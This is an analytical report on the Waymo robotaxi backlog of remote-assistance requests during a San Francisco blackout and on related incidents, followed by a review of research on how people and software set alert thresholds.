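| About 5 PM | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and agents take longer to answer |
| About 5:55 PM | Waymo suspends its rides and speeds up parking the cars or calling them back |
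| Next day | Service resumes except where the power is still out |

Cars handled dark signals for about five hours before the backlog of requests formed, so the outage alone did not cause it. Night was falling at about 5 PM, and the streets were congested. Darkness or congestion could have made the cars less certain, but Waymo did not explain why requests rose when they did.

The company then took almost an hour to suspend service. After it did, cars already on the road still had to park or drive to a depot, often through more dark intersections.

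### Counting the stops

Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the blackout area. They had 1,593 "stoppage events", which the commission defines as stops of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or emergency crews had to retrieve the cars manually, including some that had parked out of the way.

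Some accounts report the number of stops as the number of vehicles. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, nearly twice as many as were there. The average was about two stops per vehicle, although some cars may have had many and others none.

The total is also an uncertain measure of trouble at dark signals. It includes stops that Waymo attributes to ordinary traffic, other drivers' behavior and the general congestion. It leaves out waits shorter than two minutes, even though 90 seconds is a long time to block a busy intersection.

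Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if all 1,593 stops had happened at dark signals, there would have been fewer than 23 stops per 100 crossings. Most crossings therefore went smoothly, as Waymo maintains.

The disruption caused by the other stops depends on how long they lasted. If each had lasted two minutes, the minimum, the cars would have been stopped for a combined 53 hours, which is an average of about five stopped cars at any moment between noon and 11 PM. If the stops had averaged ten minutes, the total would have been about 265 hours, or 24 cars at any moment. At a city hearing on March 2, 2026, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

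### Blocked emergency crews

Waymo told the commission that it could not speculate about the experience of emergency crews, but knew of two cases in which crews had moved its cars. The city gave a more serious account at the March hearing. According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo vehicles obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

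The three vehicles that caused obstructions may account for much of the harm, even though there were 1,593 stops. A company that judged the evening by the 96% of stops that resolved themselves would overlook these three vehicles. The backlog may not explain all three obstructions, because the substation fire started before the blackout and the surge in requests came hours later. SFCTA does not give times for the obstructions.

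The surge also slowed Waymo's answers on its hotline for police, firefighters and ambulance crews. City officials complained that Waymo had taken almost an hour to respond in one case. A firefighter stuck behind a stopped car can tell agents that its request is more urgent than the others, which the car may not be able to report. The overload delayed both the cars' requests and the calls that could have helped agents decide which requests to answer first.

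Both sides agreed at the hearing that the city relies too much on emergency crews to move disabled cars. One alternative is to move them remotely. Tesla lets its remote operators drive a stuck robotaxi at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort. Waymo does not use remote driving. It has a tool that can move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but as of February 2026 it had used this only in training.

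### Whether Waymo had enough agents

Waymo disclosed in *Advice, not control* (2026) that about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for about 43 vehicles. Half of the agents were in the United States and half in the Philippines. Waymo has not disclosed how many were on duty during the blackout.

The seemingly low ratio does not explain the backlog by itself. The 7,000 crossings averaged about 11 a minute over 11 hours. If each had prompted a request that took an agent 30 seconds, five or six agents could have kept pace. Five times as many requests would have required about 27 agents.

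So some of the assumptions in this estimate must have been wrong. Agents may have needed much longer than usual to judge a dark, crowded intersection. At three minutes per request, the higher rate would have required about 160 agents. Agents can answer only the types of request Waymo has certified them for, so many of the 70 might have been unable to help, and some were busy with other cities. Cars that asked several times before crossing would have added to the load.

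Poor handling of the queue is another possibility. Smith speculated that companies in this industry lack good ways to sort, assign and reassign requests when there are more than the staff can handle. He also noticed that some robotaxis in the pictures were blocking others. If three are stopped in a line, answering a request from the second or third achieves nothing until the first moves, so a queue that treats every car as independent can waste agents' time.

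Waymo's staffing method may have contributed too. The company told Markey that it bases staffing on the number of requests by city and time of day and on expected trips and mileage. Like the averages in the earlier storm example, these figures are of little use for predicting demand in a citywide blackout.

### The blackout marker

Waymo has since added a way to mark a region as having a blackout. Cars there receive this information and send confirmation requests less often. In signal detection terms, the marker indicates that the base rate of dark traffic signals has risen.

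An invented example shows how much this can help. Suppose a car recognizes 99% of dark signals and mistakes one lit signal in 1,000 for a dark one. If one signal in 1,000 is dark on a normal day, only about half of the signals that look dark to the car are dark, so asking an agent makes sense. In a blackout that has put out half of the signals, 99.9% of those that look dark are dark, so asking is almost always a waste of time.

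The marker helps only while it is correct. If power returns to a neighborhood and the marker stays on, about half of a car's "dark" readings there will again be wrong, but the car may no longer send requests about them. Drawing the marked region too large causes the same problem at its edges. If Waymo draws the region too small or switches the marker on late, cars it doesn't yet cover will keep sending requests.

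The marker also shows only that the lights are out, while agents had to confirm that it was safe and appropriate to go as well. During the blackout, police officers directed traffic by hand at some intersections, where a car must follow the officer instead of the four-way-stop rule.

In November 2026, Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles, apparently its entire fleet, because they could fail to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The recall followed a collision in which a car had been following an officer's directions when something temporarily hid the officer (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*). Waymo finished updating the software on November 6, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

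Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, lists outages among the usual reasons police direct traffic. None of these reports connects the collision with a blackout or with the marker. But a setting that makes cars more decisive at dark signals is riskier if they can lose track of the person directing traffic. Waymo could reduce the risk by having cars skip the question about the lights but still ask when they detect someone directing traffic.

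### The surge alert

Waymo's staff now receive an alert when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase, so that they can respond sooner. Such an alert could have shortened the 55 minutes between the surge and the suspension of service. It would probably not have helped at noon, because requests were still arriving at a normal rate.

An alert based on the number of dark signals the cars detected, instead of the number of requests, might have come hours earlier. It would also produce more false alarms, since most power failures are small and Waymo's cars had handled those successfully. If staff suspended service each time, they would strand passengers for no reason.

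The blackout marker can also interfere with the surge alert. Once staff mark a region, cars there send fewer requests, so the count that triggers the alert falls even if conditions on the streets are getting worse. Waymo would then need another sign of trouble, such as the number of cars that have been stopped for more than two minutes.

### Triage and smaller fleets

At the hearing, Waymo also described a triage system for ranking operational problems, but the public account does not include the ranking method. The system's value depends on whether it ranks the few most harmful stops highest.

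That would be hard to do from the cars' data alone, because a car blocking an ambulance may send much the same request as one blocking a delivery van. If the system ranks requests mainly by waiting time, it may put a car in an empty side street ahead of one that has just stopped outside a fire station. Calls from emergency crews should help if someone answers the hotline. Waymo says it has given its hotline dispatchers more training.

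Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, described a more direct way to protect its staff. It monitors how busy its remote agents are and, if necessary, brings in more agents, moves work to another center or reduces the number of robotaxis available. Having fewer cars on the road reduces requests in the next hour, but passengers lose service and cars that are already stuck aren't helped, so the company has to act before the queue is long.

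Under that approach, Waymo would have withdrawn cars in the early afternoon of December 20, while they were still handling the outage. Zoox has not shown how well its approach works in a blackout as large as San Francisco's.

### One wrong answer in Austin

Short queues do not guarantee correct answers. At about 7:55 AM on January 12, 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside encountered a school bus in Austin, Texas. The bus was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms extended. Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop there.

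NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the automated car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. The car then sent a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, and nobody crashed.

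In this case the car's caution was right, and the human agent's answer undid it. The agent's reason for answering "No" is unknown, because the NTSB was still investigating the cause and its preliminary account mentions no surge in requests. The agent's location rules out one explanation, the use of overseas staff, which Markey has criticized.

Waymo and other companies say their cars can reject bad advice. That safeguard works when the car has good evidence of its own, such as when an agent suggests a path and the car detects a cyclist in it. It is much weaker when the car asks a factual question because it is unsure of the answer.

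As a remedy, Waymo could let the car act on one agent's "yes" but require a second agent to confirm a "no", because a mistaken "no" could kill a child, while a mistaken "yes" only keeps the car waiting for a while. If each agent wrongly answered "no" once in 100 cases and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong only once in 10,000. However, the same poor camera view could mislead both agents, and the extra checks would lengthen the queue in a blackout.

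Regulators also scrutinized the cars' software. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Waymo acknowledged that its cars could stop for a school bus and then move off before the bus's signals ended. Waymo had updated the software by then. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the known incidents happened after the update, and that NHTSA began reviewing in November 2026 whether the update was adequate. These reports do not show how many of the incidents involved an agent.

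### When a car never asks

Waymo's agents respond to requests rather than watching the cars continuously, so a car that fails to recognize a problem may get no help. Closed freeway lanes may be one such problem. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo updated its software in June and made more remote assistance available for cars that enter freeway construction zones.

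Cars drove in closed freeway lanes in eight more cases between October 1 and November 6, and in three more on November 9. California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. It filed a second recall in November for this fault and was still working on a remedy. Remote help after a car has entered a construction zone can limit the danger to workers but cannot prevent the entry.

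Philip Koopman, an engineer who specializes in the safety of automated vehicles, thinks regulators should judge whether the car and the agent together are acceptably safe (*Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, 2026). The Austin case supports this, because testing the car alone would count its stop in its favor, and testing the agent alone would not show what the car did with the agent's answer.

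### Rules and missing figures

Several rules already apply to parts of remote assistance. Zoox told Markey that it follows California's training requirements for remote staff. California's AB 1777 covers communication between companies and emergency crews, including orders to keep cars away from an emergency scene. In 2025, before the blackout, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's program against a voluntary industry guide to best practice. The audit looked at training, daily operations and whether the agents were advising instead of driving.

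In spring 2026, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reported that no federal standards governed remote assistance for autonomous vehicles. The report drew on answers from seven companies, all of which refused to disclose how often their agents step in. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that Markey asked NHTSA to investigate. He also announced a bill that, according to his office, would set standards for where agents work, their qualifications, communication delays and what companies must report.

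Communication delay mattered less in the blackout than the time cars spent waiting for an agent. Waymo puts the typical one-way delay at 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad, while the shortest stop in the blackout count lasted two minutes. A rule on communication delay would not help a car whose request is waiting in a queue, but a reporting rule could help if it covered waiting times during surges.

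Waymo has resisted some rules of this kind. It told the California commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues for the rulemaking to address. It also opposed any required response time for the staff who help passengers, arguing that staffing needs change as the fleet grows and the cars improve. A fixed ratio of cars to the agents who answer the cars' requests would have the same weakness. Waymo says its cars request help less often per mile than before, so the 4,488 vehicles it had in November might need no more agents than 3,000 did in February.

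Outsiders cannot check this, because Waymo treats the frequency of requests and the ratio of agents to vehicles as trade secrets. At the March hearing, it also would not say when it would have enough capacity to respond faster. Its account of the blackout omits how many requests there were, how many were unnecessary, how long they waited for an answer and how many agents could answer them. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether Waymo most needed a higher threshold, a better queue or more people.

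## Who can set an alert threshold well

The best threshold depends on how well the system distinguishes real problems from normal conditions, how often real problems occur, and how serious a false alarm and a miss each are. Supervisors, organizations and software each have different parts of this information.

### Supervisors who set their own thresholds

In 1998, Lehto, Papastavrou and Giffen compared people who adjusted a warning threshold themselves with people whose system set the best threshold automatically. According to Botzer and colleagues, the two groups performed almost equally well, although the first group moved the threshold in the wrong direction about 30% of the time.

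One possible reason is that setting the threshold slightly too high or too low does little harm. In the worked example, if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is about 1.8. Setting it at 1.5 or 2.1 increases the total loss by 5% to 7%, but setting it at 0.6 more than doubles the loss.

Botzer and colleagues then tested what information helps people choose a threshold. In their first experiment, 72 engineering students ran a simulated quality check. A system labeled each product red (possibly faulty) or green (possibly intact), and the students decided whether to produce it with no other evidence. They set the system's threshold before each batch of 40 products and could change it after every ten.

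All the students knew the share of faulty products, which was 15% or 85%, and the penalties, which were 50 points for one kind of error and 120 for the other. A third had only this information. Another third also saw the hit and false-alarm rates for each threshold they considered, and the rest saw the PPV and NPV instead.

The table shows the average settings, converted from logarithms to values of β, the measure used in the formula for the best threshold. A higher β means the system flags fewer products.

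| Faulty products | Costlier error | Best β | β chosen with PPV and NPV | β chosen with hit and false-alarm rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Miss | 2.4 | 5.6 | 1.5 |
| 15% | False alarm | 14 | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| 85% | Miss | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| 85% | False alarm | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.96 |

Students who saw the PPV and NPV responded well to the share of faulty products but almost ignored the penalties. With 15% of products faulty, they should have raised β almost sixfold when false alarms began to carry the larger penalty, but they raised it by only about a fifth. Students who saw hit and false-alarm rates adjusted too little for both, and those without extra information also adjusted too little.

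The group given PPV and NPV lost an average of 8.7 points per product, compared with 9.9 for the group given hit and false-alarm rates and 11.8 for the group given neither. Only the difference between 8.7 and 11.8 was statistically significant. The reported rates imply a d′ of about 2.5, so students could have kept the loss to about 5 points by using the best thresholds and always following the system. They followed it 90% to 95% of the time.

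The second experiment, with 57 students, changed the share of faulty products and the penalties separately. At first, 30% of products were faulty, a false alarm cost 120 points and a miss cost 50, so the best β was 5.6. Either raising the share of faulty products to 85% or cutting the false-alarm penalty to 9 points should have lowered β to about 0.42.

Students who saw the PPV and NPV first set the threshold at 3.7. They lowered it too far, to 0.20, when more products were faulty, but only to 1.5 when the penalty fell. Students who saw hit and false-alarm rates started at 1.7 and went down to about 0.7 in both cases. Students lost an average of 7.5 points per product with the PPV and NPV, 9.5 with hit and false-alarm rates, and 12.8 with neither.

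The students' explanations suggest why the PPV and NPV helped most. Many said they aimed for about 95% on one measure and 85% on the other. The PPV and NPV depend on the base rate, so keeping them near those targets when the base rate changes requires a large change in the threshold, much as the formula does. Hit and false-alarm rates don't depend on the base rate, so students who applied the same targets to them stayed near the middle of the scale. The groups spent about the same time choosing, so extra effort doesn't explain the difference.

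This rule of thumb would be dangerous when real events are rare. In the worked example, where the base rate is 1%, a supervisor who wanted a PPV of 80% would need a threshold of about 3.7, and the system would then catch only about one real event in 20. Botzer and colleagues recognize this risk and recommend setting thresholds automatically from a formula whenever possible.

### Why experience may not help

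According to Meyer and Sheridan, supervisors react strongly to false alarms, which makes it hard for them to judge the right threshold, and they have difficulty collecting the information they need to set it.

When an event is rare, it is very hard to compare alert thresholds from experience. Suppose a hospital unit has one cardiac arrest a month, and a nurse wants to know whether one setting catches 90% of arrests and another 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the nurse would need to see about 200 arrests at each setting, which would take almost 17 years per setting. The nurse may hear dozens of false alarms in a single shift, so the drawbacks of a sensitive setting are much easier to notice than its benefits.

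People may not know which setting has worked better for them. In the experiment by Gadala and colleagues, 35 of the 47 participants named a favorite after using both settings of the spell-checker. They were not significantly more likely to name the setting with which they had made fewer errors. Better spellers were no better at choosing, and neither were people for whom the settings made a large difference. However, participants judged the settings only from what they had noticed while editing, and feedback on their errors might have helped them choose.

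An organization couldn't easily choose the setting for people with a simple rule about ability, because the better setting also depended on how hard the passage was. On easy passages, more able participants did better with the sensitive setting, while less able participants did better with the less sensitive one. On hard passages, less able participants did better with the sensitive setting, and the setting hardly mattered for more able participants. The evidence that ability matters by itself is weak, since only one of eight tests was statistically significant, but three of the four tests that combined ability with difficulty were significant.

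Letting people choose their own alert threshold seemed to help in a simulated computer-security task. *Using warning systems with adaptable thresholds* (Wiczorek and Zirk, 2019) compared a fixed low threshold with one that participants could adjust. Participants who could adjust it reported more trust and a lower workload, complied with more alerts and performed better. But they tended to choose high thresholds, so the benefit may have come from the higher threshold rather than from choosing it. A comparison group with the same thresholds but no choice would help separate the two effects.

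Participants who were more willing to take financial risks chose higher thresholds. Wiczorek and Zirk recommend adjustable thresholds for less safety-critical work such as computer security. If supervisors at a refinery could adjust the thresholds, the protection of people nearby could depend on who was on duty.

### How perceived risk changes checking

The same threshold can also produce different amounts of work, depending on how dangerous people think the events are. In Wiczorek and Meyer's *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* (2016), 72 students looked for the number 3 in a blurred picture of nine digits. The picture disappeared after one second, and an automated system indicated whether the number was there. Students gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 10 for a wrong one. They could give up 2 points to see the picture again for three seconds.

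Some students thought of the task as cancer screening with an alarm system, and others as sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid. In both versions, a second look was worth buying if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points, yet students bought one more often in the cancer version.

The difference appeared mainly with a false-alarm-prone system (PPV 60%, NPV 80%). Students using it re-checked more than any other group in the cancer version and less than any other group in the tissue version. In the cancer version, they frequently re-checked both alerts and silences. With a miss-prone system (PPV 80%, NPV 60%), students mainly re-checked silences in both versions.

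Students also re-checked silences more than alerts when PPV and NPV were both 80%. Wiczorek and Meyer think people may worry more about a possible miss than about a possible false alarm. They advise caution, partly because students in the tissue version were still looking for a target, so the two types of tissue were not really equivalent.

A trial may not show how much work an alert threshold will create in real use. If supervisors think little is at stake during the trial, they may accept most of the system's verdicts. When they believe that lives depend on the same alerts, they may check many more of them, and a threshold that seemed manageable could cause a backlog.

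### What an organization can learn

An organization can combine records from many supervisors. A hospital group with 100 units like the nurse's would have 200 cardiac arrests in two months, while a single unit would take 17 years to have that many. If the group records every outcome, including arrests with no preceding alert, it can compare hit rates as well as false alarms.

Many records are incomplete. Dartmouth-Hitchcock's *Alarm Management*, from a US hospital group, describes an analysis of more than 150,000 hours of patient monitoring. Lowering the alert threshold from 88% to 80% blood oxygen reduced blood oxygen alerts by 88%, and adding a 15-second delay removed 71% of the rest. Together, the two changes would eliminate about 97% of the original alerts, but these figures alone don't show how many patients in danger the hospital would miss.

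Hospital staff can also adapt the default thresholds to each patient. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* compared 15 care providers using default settings with 15 using settings adapted to their patients. The group with adapted settings received fewer alerts and responded at a higher rate. A higher response rate is useful only if the settings still catch the events that matter, so a hospital would need to check for missed events as well as response rate.

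An organization also has to learn how supervisors use the alerts. *An experimental comparison of conservative versus optimal collision avoidance warning system thresholds* (Lehto, Papastavrou and colleagues, 2000) uses a mathematical model to show that the best threshold for a driver and a warning system together generally differs from the best threshold for the system alone. Manufacturers can measure in a laboratory how well a system distinguishes events that need an alert from those that don't, but they may not know what their customers' staff can see or how much time those staff have.

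### Who bears the harm of a miss

Even an organization with good data may choose a poor threshold if other people bear most of the harm. Suppose that in the worked example a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, counting everyone's losses. The best threshold is then 1.0, at which the system catches about eight of the ten real events.

If the organization bears the full burden of false alarms but only a tenth of the harm from misses, the best threshold for the organization is about 2.1, at which the system catches only four or five events. The organization could use the formula correctly, with excellent data, and still leave patients or passengers with too little protection.

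Supervisors can have the opposite incentive. If a manager blames them for every miss but ignores the time they spend on false alarms, they may prefer a threshold that is too low. Neither group should therefore decide alone how to weigh misses against false alarms. A regulator could set a minimum detection rate or require organizations to publish their misses. Outsiders have difficulty judging thresholds without such records. For example, Waymo changed its settings after the San Francisco blackout but has not released the records outsiders would need to judge them.

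### What software can adjust

Software can recalculate a threshold far more often than a committee can, but people still have to specify how bad each kind of error is. Automatic adjustment works best when the software can measure the relevant change directly. Gadala and colleagues cite Meyer and Sheridan's suggestion that a monitor for newborns could adjust its threshold as the baby gains weight. Weight changes slowly and is easy to measure, so the software is unlikely to measure it wrongly.

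Masimo's *Adaptive Threshold Alarm* describes a commercial system whose blood-oxygen threshold follows each patient's usual level. In the company's analysis of 32 million data points, with the standard threshold at 90%, the adaptive system cut audible alerts by 86%, while a 15-second delay cut them by 68%. Both used the same separate rule for rapid drops in oxygen. With the threshold at 85%, the reductions were 96% for the adaptive system and 94% for the delay, so adaptation added little. The figures come from the manufacturer and measure alerts but not missed emergencies.

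Adapting to the supervisor is harder. In *SAHRTA* (2020), software estimated the workload of people supervising robots and adjusted its support accordingly. This lowered most measures of workload when people were overloaded. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* describes an experiment in which software took over parts of a person's work with two uncrewed vehicles if the person became worse at noticing changes. Attention was significantly better than without adaptive help. Both studies support adapting to a supervisor's condition, but neither tested changing the alert threshold.

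Researchers also disagree about whether to raise or lower a threshold when a supervisor is struggling. Conklin and colleagues would raise it for minor alerts when workload is high, to protect the supervisor's time. Zhou and Liao would lower it when the supervisor is likely to overlook hazards (*EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support*, 2022). An overloaded supervisor may need both fewer interruptions and more help noticing danger, so the two rules could conflict when workload surges.

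Zhou and Liao argue that performance is a better guide than workload because people with a low workload can still have poor awareness. Adaptive cruise control, for example, may make driving easier but drivers less vigilant. Zhou and Liao recorded the brain activity of 70 construction workers who judged whether pictures showed hazards, then tested whether software could use the recordings to sort the workers into high, medium and low performers. Even accurate sorting would not show that changing the threshold prevents accidents, and the method would require supervisors to wear a cap with electrodes.

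Conklin and colleagues would instead estimate workload from ship records. They exclude the rate at which displays change and the number of alerts unrelated to cyberattacks, because an attack could affect both. If the software used these measures, an attacker might create extra work to make it raise the threshold, then break in while minor alerts were hidden.

### When a moving threshold misleads

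If software changes an alert threshold without notice, for example during a surge when 10% of cases are real events, then an alert, or the absence of an alert, no longer means what it did before.

| Threshold | Alerts per 1,000 cases | PPV | Silent cases with a real event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 339 | 27% | About 1 in 82 |
| 1.8 | 90 | 64% | About 1 in 22 |
| 2.3 | 48 | 80% | About 1 in 15 |

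Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 2.3 makes alerts far more believable, but it also makes silence more than five times as likely to mean a missed event. A supervisor could learn how reliable the alerts are by checking them, but would learn much less about the silences, because busy people rarely check silent units.

People can take a long time to notice changes in an automated system's reliability. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an experiment in which 60 people inspected phone screens for scratches with an automated aid. During training, the aid was right 75% or 90% of the time. Its accuracy then stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points without warning. Participants checked each of its answers and pressed a button if they thought it had become less reliable.

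The table gives the drop in accuracy needed for an estimated 50% chance that a participant had pressed the button.

| Answers checked | Drop needed, starting at 75% | Drop needed, starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 points | 16 points |
| 40 | 10 points | 10 points |
| 60 | 6 points | 7 points |
| 100 | 2.5 points | 4.6 points |

The figures for 20 answers are extrapolations, because the largest drop in the experiment was 10 points. At a threshold of 1.8, the supervisor in the worked example receives about 41 alerts in a normal shift. If supervisors learned at the same rate, many would need the whole shift to notice a 10-point drop, even if they checked every alert.

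People who reported a change quickly were not always right. Under the fitted model, a typical participant had about a 31% chance of reporting a change within 100 answers when there was none if the aid started at 75%, and about a 9% chance if it started at 90%. So some of the participants' apparent sensitivity to small drops came from their readiness to suspect the aid. Participants also knew to watch for a decline, and a supervisor might not.

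People can misjudge how reliable an automated system is even when they get feedback after every decision. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) reanalyzed three experiments in which people classified ships with automated advice. After each decision, participants learned whether the advice was right and estimated its reliability. When the true reliability changed without warning, their estimates followed slowly and did not fully catch up. Participants also gave a lot of weight to the latest few results, so a short run of errors could make a reliable system seem unreliable.

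Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, analyzed a chess experiment in which the quality of AI advice suddenly fell. People's performance dropped sharply and then recovered only partly. They might have recovered further if they had had more than ten trials after the change, but a supervisor in an emergency might not have time to adapt.

People may also not make full use of a better threshold, so it might produce a smaller benefit than the formula predicts. *Leaving money on the table* tested 127 people with diagnostic aids of different quality. Their decisions fell furthest short of the best possible use of the aid when it was most reliable.

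These experiments mostly changed the quality of the advice, whereas moving a threshold trades one kind of error for another. Some threshold changes, such as one that lowers the PPV from 64% to 27%, would be easier to notice than a 10-point drop. The objection is therefore strongest for cases where the system stays silent, since the supervisor gets the least feedback on those.

### Announced changes and fewer modes

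One response is to tell supervisors whenever the threshold changes, so they don't have to discover it from errors. The message should include what the change means for them, for example "about one alert in four is now true" or "silent units now need more checks". In Botzer and colleagues' second experiment, students who saw the PPV and NPV followed the system 97% of the time, compared with 92% for those with no extra information. Following it was the right choice, so the information helped them use the system as well as set its threshold.

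A supervisor can miss a brief announcement of a mode change during a flood of alerts, and one starting a new shift may never have seen it. The current mode should therefore stay visible on the screen. Software should also avoid switching back and forth between modes when conditions are near a limit, for the same reason that plants use deadbands on alerts.

Having fewer modes makes them easier to learn and can reduce accuracy only slightly. Suppose the share of real events varies between 1% and 10%, a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and the team has time to handle every alert. The team could use a normal threshold of 1.8 and switch to a surge threshold of 0.6 when the share rises above about 3.4%. At that switching point, where the two modes fit worst, the total loss would be only about 26% higher than with a threshold perfectly adjusted to the share of real events.

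The team needs extra staff for this surge mode because the lower threshold produces so many alerts. Without extra staff, a threshold near 1.8 with good ranking would be safer. An organization can work out these limits in advance and make the staffing change part of the mode, so nobody has to calculate a threshold in an emergency.

Modes also suit supervisors' abilities. The students in Botzer and colleagues' study usually knew which way to move the threshold but not how far. With a few prepared modes, the organization sets the threshold for each condition, and the supervisor only has to recognize the condition. For example, a supervisor may know that a storm has covered the cameras with water before the software can detect that its readings are wrong.

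The supervisor can still choose the wrong mode, for example by lowering the threshold during a surge of sensor noise. Checking five independent alerts before switching, as in the earlier example, would catch most of these mistakes.
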